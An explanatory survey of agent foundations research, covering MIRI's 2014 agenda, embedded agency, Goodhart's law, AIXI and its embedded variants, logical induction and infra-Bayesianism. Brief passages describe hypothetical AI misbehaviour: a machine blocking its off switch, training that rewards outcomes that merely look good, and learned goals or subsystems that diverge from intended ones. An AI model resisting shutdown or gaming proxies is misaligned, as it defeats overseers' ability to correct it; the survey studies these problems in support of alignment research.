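# Agent foundations: the search for a principled theory of agency and whether one can be found

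## What agent foundations is and what it sets out to find

Agent foundations is a line of research that tries to state, in exact mathematical terms, what an agent is and how it forms beliefs, holds goals and chooses actions. It developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Most researchers in the field work on it because they expect AI systems to surpass human abilities and doubt that anyone can make such systems safe without understanding what sort of thing they are. The work consists mostly of definitions, thought experiments and proofs. Researchers have not yet found the theory they are looking for, and they disagree about whether it exists.

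### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is a system that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The outcomes it steers towards are its goals. People are agents, and companies, chess programs and a growing number of AI products are too, at least roughly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, lists AI systems that already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate hazardous industrial processes, and cites their spread as a reason to want at least a preliminary account of agency.

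Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The problem is more acute for agents than for other software, because an agent that searches through plans can use anything in its model of the world. *Agents are dangerous*, an introductory essay from within the field, gives this as a reason to worry about agents in particular.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. A system that always chooses this way is an expected utility maximiser. For example, a delivery robot can go by the bridge or by the ring road. Its designers give an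 early delivery a utility of 10, an on-time delivery 7 and a missed delivery 0. The bridge gets the parcel there early, except on the one day in five when the bridge is shut and the delivery fails. The ring road always gets it there on time. The bridge's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the ring road's is 7, so the robot takes the bridge. If the chance of closure rose to two in five, the bridge's expected utility would fall to 6 and the robot should take the ring road.

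The sum is easy because the example supplies the inputs that are hard to get. The robot has a complete list of what might happen, correct probabilities, a clear set of options, a settled answer to what would happen if it took the option it does not take, and scores that match what the designers want. Agent foundations is largely the study of where those inputs could come from.

### The agenda of 2014

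Soares and Fallenstein set out the original agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), republished as a book chapter in 2017. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They thought testing alone would not be enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board without radio would never have revealed this.

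Besides testing, they wanted a formal understanding, meaning a precise statement of the problem the system is to solve and a precise reason to expect that this system solves it. The reason has to wait until the system exists, but people can work on the statement now. They use chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered him in 1950 by describing ideal play, which consists of laying out the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to say what a practical method is meant to approximate.

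The programme chooses its problems by the same reasoning. In a 2015 essay, MIRI asked what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. One example is writing a program to fill the universe with as much diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four others) as possible. The goal involves no ethics, but nobody knows how to write the program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter with robot factories at its disposal. Brute force works when a box outside the machine issues a score, because the machine can try every hypothesis about the box and take the actions that the surviving hypotheses rate highest. Even then, the box must be indestructible, or the machine's best plan is to open it and set the score by hand. The diamond goal comes with no such score, so the program would have to find and count the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. Nobody knows how to build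 a model that allows this, even with unlimited computing power, which means that a concept is missing.

A commenter on the copy of *MIRI's Approach* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, thought this made the problem needlessly difficult. The commenter suggested testing safety early, on a population of childlike systems, and breeding from the safest designs as they grow. The commenter also thought the question reflected an old obsession in computer science with exact solutions. MIRI has a good answer on exactness, which is that the solution in principle is not meant to be run, just as the chess computer Deep Blue did not search the full tree. The disagreement about early testing is real. The oscillator example is a reason not to rely on early tests, since a design can pass every test whose author did not think of radio, but it is not a reason to skip them, and MIRI calls them essential.

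Soares and Fallenstein then kept only problems that were tractable, neglected by others, specific to alignment, and unsafe to leave to an AI, which left six topics. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) explains the last criterion by arguing that a machine with the wrong goals may never have a reason to fix them, even though it has every reason to improve its own eyesight.

The agenda opens with realistic world-models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and rules out those that the data contradict. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, adds actions and rewards. Both are defined as separate from the world they study. A real machine is part of its world, so it should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments those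 are and what "simple" means among them. They also generalise the diamond problem and call it ontology identification. A goal stated in terms of atoms has to still apply after the machine discovers that the world runs on quantum physics.

In decision theory, they ask what makes an action the best one available. Expected utility compares what would happen under each action, but a deterministic program will take only one of them. Suppose such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program that treats its copy's move as fixed will defect. The copy will do the same, so both get the worse result, even though they could never have made different moves from each other. A program that takes this link into account needs a rule for what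 counts as a copy. The rule would have to settle whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts, and whether a program that agrees 98 per cent of the time does.

Logical uncertainty is the state of not knowing what follows from things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it. Picture a box with an elaborate ball-run inside, one chute in and two chutes out. Someone who has the full blueprint may still not know which chute the ball will leave by, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Almost all practical reasoning is like this, and in 2014 there was no satisfactory account of which probabilities a limited reasoner should give to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. (Logical induction, in 2016, was an early answer.)

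An agent that improves itself, or builds a better one, has to trust something cleverer than it is. It cannot check every move its successor would make, because if it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It has to reason about the successor in the abstract, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The natural argument is that the agent's own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. In formal logic that argument leads to contradiction, for reasons that go back to Kurt Gödel. One aim of the agenda is to find how an agent could reach the same confidence without the contradiction.

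Error tolerance covers the case where the programmers made a mistake and want to intervene. A machine with an off switch gains by blocking the switch if its utility function scores being switched off below carrying on, and by pressing it if the function scores being switched off higher. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the scores so that the machine is indifferent between the two, which Soares and Fallenstein regard as a partial solution. They use "corrigibility" for the wider property of an agent that reasons as if it may be flawed and accepts correction.

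Value specification is the question of what goals to give a machine. Nobody can write out human intentions in full, so the machine would have to learn them from examples, and examples leave gaps. If it is trained on scenes of happy people marked "good", the simplest rule that fits may favour cheap animatronic figures with smiling faces. Understanding what its makers meant would not be enough to make the machine pursue it. People understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

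Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could make progress on these problems in the near future, but were less sure that anyone could fully solve them. They also conceded that some readers see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory with no special bearing on alignment.

### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reorganizes largely the same problems around a contrast between two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, can model the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input or output channels, is smaller than her surroundings, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI is a good theory of agents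 like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good one for agents like Emmy. They divide the difficulty into four areas.

Their example for decision theory is a program that has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note and can end up taking the five. The program has access to its own code. It searches for a proof that "taking the five yields *x*, and taking the ten yields *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now let *P* be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose *P* had a proof. A long enough search would find it and the program would take the five, making the first half of *P* true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always holds. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the program's own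 logic can prove this. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true can also prove *P*. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the five. Adding a little uncertainty does not reliably prevent this, because the same reasoning can still work within, say, the 95 per cent of cases where the program has no uncertainty about its situation.

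Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside the world they describe. An agent whose predictions affect what they predict is like a mapmaker drawing a road that is still under construction. If the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

Robust delegation is about handing a task to someone more capable, including one's own later self. A driver heading to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not each step, and trusts their later self to manage the rest. Demski and Garrabrant ask what could justify that trust when the later self is much more intelligent or is a different machine.

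Subsystem alignment is the problem of getting an agent's parts to serve the goals of the whole. An agent that builds houses may set up a sub-agent to build the stairs. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it will build them at the expense of the rest of the house, but if it has to care about the whole house, delegating to it has not made the job any smaller. A misaligned subsystem can also arise by accident, when a search for good solutions finds one that is itself a search process with a slightly different goal.

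The motive changed most between the two papers. Demski and Garrabrant present the four areas as a puzzle about how the world works, compare their research to science rather than engineering, and say they are not linking each problem directly to a particular way AI might fail. They do not, for example, expect a real machine to take five dollars because of Löb's theorem. They worry that developers who still hold the wrong basic concepts will be in a bad position when they build powerful AI.

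### Proxies under pressure

John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, tried to link agent foundations more closely to safety in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts with a plan he calls obviously stupid, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to produce the good ones. The plan has two problems. First, people label as good what looks good to them, so the training rewards outcomes that look good, whether or not they are. Second, the AI may learn a goal that fits the labels during training but conflicts with them in other situations, much as evolution selected people for reproduction but people use condoms.

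These gaps are tolerable when there is little optimisation pressure. Wentworth then turns to Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimise hard for a stand-in, it stops being a good one. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for weight and got lumps of steel. Powerful AI means a great deal of optimisation, so a rough stand-in for human wishes will fail in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more cautious method. Take a pool of options in which the score is wrong by at most *c* on average, and pick at random from the best-scoring fraction *f*. The expected overestimate is then at most *c*/*f*, so the guarantee weakens as the selection gets stricter. With an average error of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 when picking from the top half and 10 when picking from the top one per cent.

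Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every stand-in must eventually fail, and his counterexample comes from security. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its secrets by radio, so they make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal activity. That is not enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret. Zero mutual information is a stronger condition, under which learning the signal doesn't change the probabilities of the secret, so no way of analysing the signal will help an eavesdropper. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up in this way a "True Name". He concludes that alignment needs True Names for human values, or for something that points to them, and for optimisers and goals, so that people could inspect a trained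 system for a goal they did not intend. Those definitions depend on others, such as world model, abstraction and counterfactual, as a definition of force depends on mass and acceleration, so a question about safety leads to the problems of agent foundations.

Readers of *Why Agent Foundations?* criticised its example. One objected that no real device achieves zero mutual information and that no finite set of measurements could confirm it. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the option that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because at worst the proxy underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. The mathematics is right, but the error bound has to hold in situations that nobody has examined, which was the original difficulty. Another reader pointed out that the radio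 signal and the device's power use might each carry no information about a key and still reveal it together, for example if one carries a random bit and the other carries whether a one-bit key matches it. A guarantee of this kind covers only the channels its author thought of, and Bird and Layzell's oscillator used one that a designer could easily have left out.

The weakest point in Wentworth's argument is that he shows some concepts have robust formulations but doesn't argue that the concepts alignment needs are among them. A sympathetic commenter conceded this. Others doubted that they are, because a person's preferences come from a lifetime of experience, contradict one another and are easy to manipulate. Wentworth replied that subjects tend to look messy until someone finds the right concept, as he had found in systems biology, and that competitive markets with reputations produce good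 nails even though the value of a nail is complicated. His reply is a reason to keep looking, but a theory of markets is weak evidence about human values. Another commenter rejected the choice between luck and True Names, arguing that training can push a system away from accepting correction to varying degrees, and that ordinary methods stop working only at the extreme.

### What the name covers

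In the narrow sense, agent foundations means the 2014 agenda and the work that directly follows it. Some people use the name even more narrowly. The Issawiki reference page *Agent foundations* suggests that readers may mistake the four topics on reliable design for the whole agenda, and forget error tolerance and value specification, because MIRI concentrated on those four.

The broad sense covers any research aimed at a foundational understanding of agency. *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, a LessWrong question thread, distinguishes it from the narrow sense. One contributor to the thread would begin by modelling simple natural optimising systems such as viruses, then move on to cells, bodies and eventually powerful agents. On this approach, a body's defences against cancer already solve a problem of subsystem alignment. *Agent Foundations*, the Alignment Forum's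 topic page, falls between the broad and narrow senses. Its open questions come mostly from embedded agency, but it also asks what kinds of agent evolution or machine training should be expected to produce. If the proof-based puzzles of 2014 led nowhere, that would count heavily against the narrow programme but hardly at all against the biological one.

### What would count as success

*Our research agenda*, from the small research group Dovetail, admits that the problems lack well-defined success criteria and that part of the task is to find definitions others will accept. Still, people in the field share many of the same hopes. They want exact definitions of terms such as agent, goal and optimiser. Wentworth would test such a definition by using both proof and experiment to show that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. They want theorems that apply to bounded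 agents, those with limited time, memory and computing power. Soares counts a solution that assumes unlimited computing as progress, but only as an intermediate step. They also want results that people can use to build or check AI. MIRI speaks of tools to inspect and analyse a powerful search process before anyone deploys it. Dovetail hopes to turn the informal arguments for catastrophic risk into theorems, and to tell safe designs from dangerous ones by general features such as how strongly a system optimises and over what domain.

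### Three separate claims

The case for agent foundations contains three claims that supporters and critics often treat as one: that a theory of agency exists to be found, that people can find it in time, and that having it would make AI safer.

Cole Wyeth, who works in the field, disputes the claim that a principled theory of agency exists in *We are confused about agency*. Wyeth thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents but sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for bounded ones. Agency may resemble life, which has unifying principles such as evolution and limits set by thermodynamics, but otherwise has an endless variety of mechanisms. A related doubt, raised in the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, is that no clear boundary in the world separates agents from everything else. One of Wyeth's critics replied that flaws in a theory usually mean a better one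 can be found, and that a theory of bounded agents should become the known theory of ideal agents as the bounds go to infinity. Wyeth answered, correctly, that this describes what a clean theory would look like if there were one. The two still disagree about how often such theories turn up outside physics.

Whether people can find the theory in time depends on both how fast AI advances and how hard the mathematics is. Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or in a hundred, but that leaves open whether ten years would be enough to find the theory. The critic who argued that a clean theory exists compared AI safety to spaceflight at the stage of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation. Tsiolkovsky published that equation in 1903, 66 years before the Moon landing.

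Wyeth notes that even agents with a sound theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run, so people with a general theory of agency might still be unable to tell what a particular system believes or to correct it. Wyeth would rather work directly on the narrower questions of what it means for a machine's knowledge to be legible and for one system to reliably accept correction from another. Both questions are on or near Soares and Fallenstein's list, and an answer to either could be useful even if no unified theory of agency exists.

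## Theorems about ideal reasoners

Hutter's AIXI is the nearest thing the field has to a finished theory of agency. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. At step *t*, in a life that ends at step *m*, it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_t+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

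The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *p* is a program for a fixed universal computer *U* that takes in the agent's actions and prints percepts, and each program is one hypothesis about the world. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that output exactly the percepts in the formula when given the actions. The early percepts are the ones the agent has already had, so this removes any program that contradicts its experience. Each remaining program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. The sums over percepts average over what the world might do, and the maxima between them are there because the agent is assumed to choose well later too, given what it has seen by then. Shannon's chess calculation has the same structure, except that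 it uses the opponent's best reply where this formula uses an average.

Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives nothing in the first program and 3 in the second. The first program is 10 bits long and the second is 12, so the first has four times the weight. With one pull left, the left lever scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 and the right scores 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI pulls left. With ten pulls left, always pulling left scores 50. Pulling right once and then keeping to the better lever scores 4 × 9 + 1 × 30 = 66, so AIXI tries the right lever first. AIXI therefore explores whenever enough time is left to use what it learns, even though its formula has no term for curiosity.

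Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters that assumes only that the environment is computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it nearly parameter-free, which is more accurate, because the choice of *U* affects which programs are short and therefore how much weight each environment gets. AIXI is defined to maximise average reward over all computable environments with these weights, so no agent can have a higher average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same average as a measure of intelligence, with AIXI as its upper limit.

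No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell which programs will ever print their next percept. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a definition rather than an algorithm, but thought it was at least limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its guess at AIXI's action and eventually stop changing it, without ever knowing that it had stopped. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) corrects this claim, citing later work by Jan Leike and Hutter. Only a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. If two actions are exactly equal in value, the estimates can keep swapping their order forever, even as they improve.

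### Why AIXI cannot model itself

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Each hypothesis also treats AIXI's actions as input from outside, so AIXI cannot consider the possibility that damage to its computer would change how it chooses. AIXI is like the video-game player in *Embedded Agency*, who acts on the game from outside it.

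An obvious fix is to let one program produce the whole history, both actions and percepts, so that the agent also predicts its own choices. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

In joint AIXI, the agent's actions become evidence about the world. Suppose one program mostly produces left pulls and gives high rewards, and another mostly produces right pulls and gives low rewards. After pulling left, joint AIXI gives more weight to the first program, even if the pull does not cause the high rewards.

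Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple rule. In the simplest world Wyeth and Hutter consider, each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability joint AIXI assigns to the percepts it receives falls towards zero. This cannot happen with ordinary AIXI, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and the total never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight.

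The theorem is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no computable sequence of actions has this effect. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can also add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. If they are rescaled to add up to one, the agent eventually predicts every deterministic world correctly, whatever actions are taken. Nobody knows whether the same holds for worlds that involve chance. AIXI certainly has no hypothesis about itself, but these results make it much less certain how badly an agent of this general kind would behave.

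The best-developed repair expands what a hypothesis may contain. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably print, even if that program consults the oracle too. The oracle can answer at random, which prevents a contradiction when a program asks what it is about to print and then prints the opposite. If such a program asks whether it will print 1 more than half the time, the oracle has to answer yes with probability one half. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer.

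An agent with access to this oracle is the same kind of object as its hypotheses, so those hypotheses can include the agent itself and others like it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a limit-computable oracle of this kind exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends the result beyond two-symbol alphabets. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because it is closer to computable than AIXI. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

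Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed another variant, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It is uncertain about both the world and its own policy, and it plans only one step ahead, relying on a prediction of what it will do after that. Its guarantees hold only if its real policy is among the policies it considers, which Catt and colleagues did not prove. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how to meet this condition, both with reflective oracles and with a related construction that the paper introduces. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed the most radical model in 2012, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is useful, because it assumes so little.

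### Logical induction

All these agents have unlimited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an account of beliefs for a reasoner with limited computing power. It starts with an example of why ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic anything implies a true statement. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for a reasoner that has not calculated the digit.

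Garrabrant and colleagues replace the standard with a market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, which is its probability that the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a public list of proved statements.

The traders are programs that take the prices so far as input and issue orders to buy and sell each day. The reasoner has to trade at its posted prices. A trader can work without assessing whether a statement is true, for example by buying "φ" and selling "not not φ" when "φ" has the lower price. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

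A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the prover lists it on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can be down by at most $4.50 before then. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor. An old argument for ordinary probability holds that rational beliefs must not let any bookmaker guarantee a profit. The logical induction criterion weakens this requirement to cover only bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently.

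Traders' orders must also change continuously with the prices. The sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" shows why. At 40 cents it is true and worth buying, and at 60 cents it is false and worth selling. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which the trader does neither. A logical inductor learns to price such sentences so close to the threshold that no efficient method can predict which side the price will fall on.

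Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day *n* the algorithm takes the first *n* traders from a list of all efficient ones, caps each one's losses at a set budget, and pools them, giving less money to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the open questions are resolved. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The pool's total gains therefore stay below a dollar. This means that no single trader can exploit the market, because if one could, the pool would make unlimited gains too, since it always contains a fixed share of that trader.

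Many properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs show that some trader could get rich if the reasoner lacked them. The price of each statement converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also learn patterns well before the prover confirms them. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. The prover can confirm this for input *n* only by running the program, which may take far longer than *n* days. A logical inductor still comes to give high probability, by day *n*, to the statement that the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. It also comes to trust its own later judgement. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 95 per cent, it already gives it about that much, with exceptions for paradoxical statements. This is relevant to Vingean reflection, although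 the later self here has more time to think rather than a better design.

Very distant digits of π show how the market handles apparent randomness. Let the *n*th statement be "the Ack(*n*, *n*)th digit of π is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out. It is used here because an efficient trader can calculate the plain *n*th digit. Suppose the digits have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, so that about one share in ten pays $1. If the price of these statements kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the prover to settle it before buying another. It would make 3 cents a share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price kept rising to 15 cents, a trader could sell instead and make 5 cents a share on average. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, the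 price of the *n*th statement on day *n* must approach 10 cents. That price moves to $0 or $1 later, when the prover works out the digit.

The example assumes that these digits have no efficiently detectable pattern, which nobody has proved. The theorem guarantees that for any margin of error there is a day after which the price stays within it, but it doesn't limit how late that day is. The trader in the example can't reinvest until the prover has reached an extremely distant digit, so the market could misprice such statements for longer than the universe has existed and still meet the criterion.

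A better algorithm could not remove this limit altogether. Suppose we could compute the days by which the price of any theorem must pass 90 cents, 99 cents and so on. We could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking whether its price passes each level in time. The search would eventually find a proof if there was one, and the price of an unprovable statement would eventually fail the check because it stays below some level short of $1. This would give us a method for deciding whether any statement is provable, and no such method exists.

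Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time abysmal, and acknowledge that it cannot devote its computation to a question that matters for a decision. It is also not guaranteed to assign sensible probabilities to what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent needs such probabilities to reason about actions it will not take, so the five-and-ten problem remains unsolved. They compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which uses the same basic method as practical systems that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. They suggested building a small version with fast traders in a limited domain, and left whether it would work as an empirical question. The results are only asymptotic, as are many in theoretical computer science. This is a weaker objection to an existence proof, but it is a good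 reason not to rely on a logical inductor at any given moment.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The aim of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to determine in which worlds one can prove that an agent will learn to do well, as learning theorists do for algorithms. The usual proofs assume that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses, which an agent smaller than its world can't expect. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a response to this problem that borrows from imprecise probability, a field that mainly interests decision theorists and economists.

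A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what might happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, known as a law, is a set of distributions that leaves open which one is right. The agent judges each policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose it knows only that the left lever pays out with a probability somewhere between 40 and 90 per cent, and the right lever with a probability of exactly 50 per cent. It pulls the right lever, because the left lever's worst case is 40 per cent. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would average it to 65 per cent and pull the left lever.

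An imaginary opponent, called Murphy, knows the agent's policy and picks the member of the set that maximizes the agent's loss. A policy's regret under a law is its loss against Murphy minus the smallest loss that any policy can achieve against him. A class of laws is learnable if a single way of choosing policies makes regret approach zero under every law in the class as the agent cares more and more about the distant future.

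In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi proves the basic theorem that every class of infra-bandits is learnable. An infra-bandit is a law in which the set of distributions for each turn depends only on the action taken in that turn, as with the levers. A policy that achieves this usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others more and more rarely but never stops trying them. Let *c* be the loss per turn that Murphy can force on an agent that always plays the best action. Whatever Murphy does, the average loss recorded for that action will in the long run be no more than about *c*. If the action the agent currently favours does worse, the agent switches. So in the long run the agent loses no more than *c* per turn, which is the best any policy can guarantee. Kosoy proved a similar result for worlds with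 finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. That condition rules out traps, which are mistakes with permanent consequences. Traps are common in the real world, and classical learning theory has no good account of them either.

Matolcsi then concludes that low regret gives only pretty weak guarantees when none of the agent's laws describes the world exactly. To illustrate his argument, suppose an agent loses 1 point for touching a hot stove and 10 points for each rainy day. Nothing the agent does affects the weather, so it should never touch the stove. One possible policy is to touch the stove every day until rain and sunshine first fail to alternate, and never again after that. If each day's weather is an independent coin toss, the pattern soon breaks and the policy loses almost nothing. A classical learner that considers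 only coin-toss worlds may therefore adopt this policy, and if the weather in fact alternates, it will touch the stove every day.

An infra-Bayesian learner whose laws are all infra-bandits may adopt the same policy. A Murphy that can make the weather alternate could also make it rain every day, which would give the learner a loss of 10 a day. Alternating weather plus the burn gives a loss of only 5 + 1 = 6, so Murphy would never choose alternating weather. The policy therefore has low regret even though it is stupid.

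Matolcsi gives an example in which richer laws do better than classical hypotheses. Suppose it rains exactly on the days whose numbers are square-free, meaning that no square above 1 divides them. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence, so a classical learner could have a policy of touching the stove whenever it sees the sequence. But a simple law captures part of the pattern: it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9, and on other days anything may happen. The worst weather this law allows is rain on two-thirds of days, for an average loss of 6.67. The square-free pattern has rain on about 61 per cent of days, and the burn brings the average loss to about 7.08. Murphy now gains by choosing this pattern, which gives the bad policy a regret of about 0.41 a day, so a law that is only roughly right about the weather is enough to stop the learner from adopting that policy.

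It is hard to find a set of laws that comes close enough to every world the agent might meet. Without such a set, the agent may have so much good luck that none of its laws explains what it has seen, and then nothing stops it from touching the stove. One proposed fix is a law that the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove stays below some limit. Matolcsi thinks this fails because the law has to specify a period for the average. Longer and longer runs of good and bad days can break any law with a fixed period. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the law depend on how much the agent cares about the future, which the definition of learnability does not allow.

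When the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that Murphy can do only what a law permits, and it learns which laws hold. If the world obeys one of the agent's laws, a patient agent does at least as well as that law guarantees. This answers the objection that planning for the worst case is paranoid, since in the worst case one has a stroke in the next minute. It does not answer Matolcsi's objection, which is about worlds where the agent's laws guarantee too little. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does not answer it either, because the advantage it reports is on the measure that the decision rule maximises.

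Kosoy's most recent work begins with *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), which gives algorithms that predict a sequence using little time and memory, with a limit on their mistakes that depends on how complex the sequence is. Solomonoff measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, which no algorithm can compute. Kosoy uses narrower measures. One is the size of the shortest list of instructions that builds the sequence by joining pieces it has already made. For example, about twenty instructions are enough to start from "01" and double it twenty times, which gives more than two million symbols. Another is the number of states a simple machine needs to work out any symbol from the digits of its position. The limit on mistakes applies to finite runs, unlike a guarantee that holds only in the limit, but the algorithms do well only on very repetitive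 sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extends the approach to related measures, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a tradeoff between efficiency and the range of patterns a predictor can express. These papers don't yet give a theory of agents, since a predictor takes no actions, but they are a step from ideal reasoners towards ones that could run on a real computer.

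### From ideal agents to real ones

A theorem of this kind can settle whether a set of requirements is consistent. Before 2016, it was not obvious that a single computable reasoner could predict theorems before its own prover reached them, end up with coherent beliefs, and trust its later self without paradox. That has now been proved. It has also been proved that no such reasoner can have a computable bound on how long it takes to become confident of theorems, and neither result depends on how AI is built.

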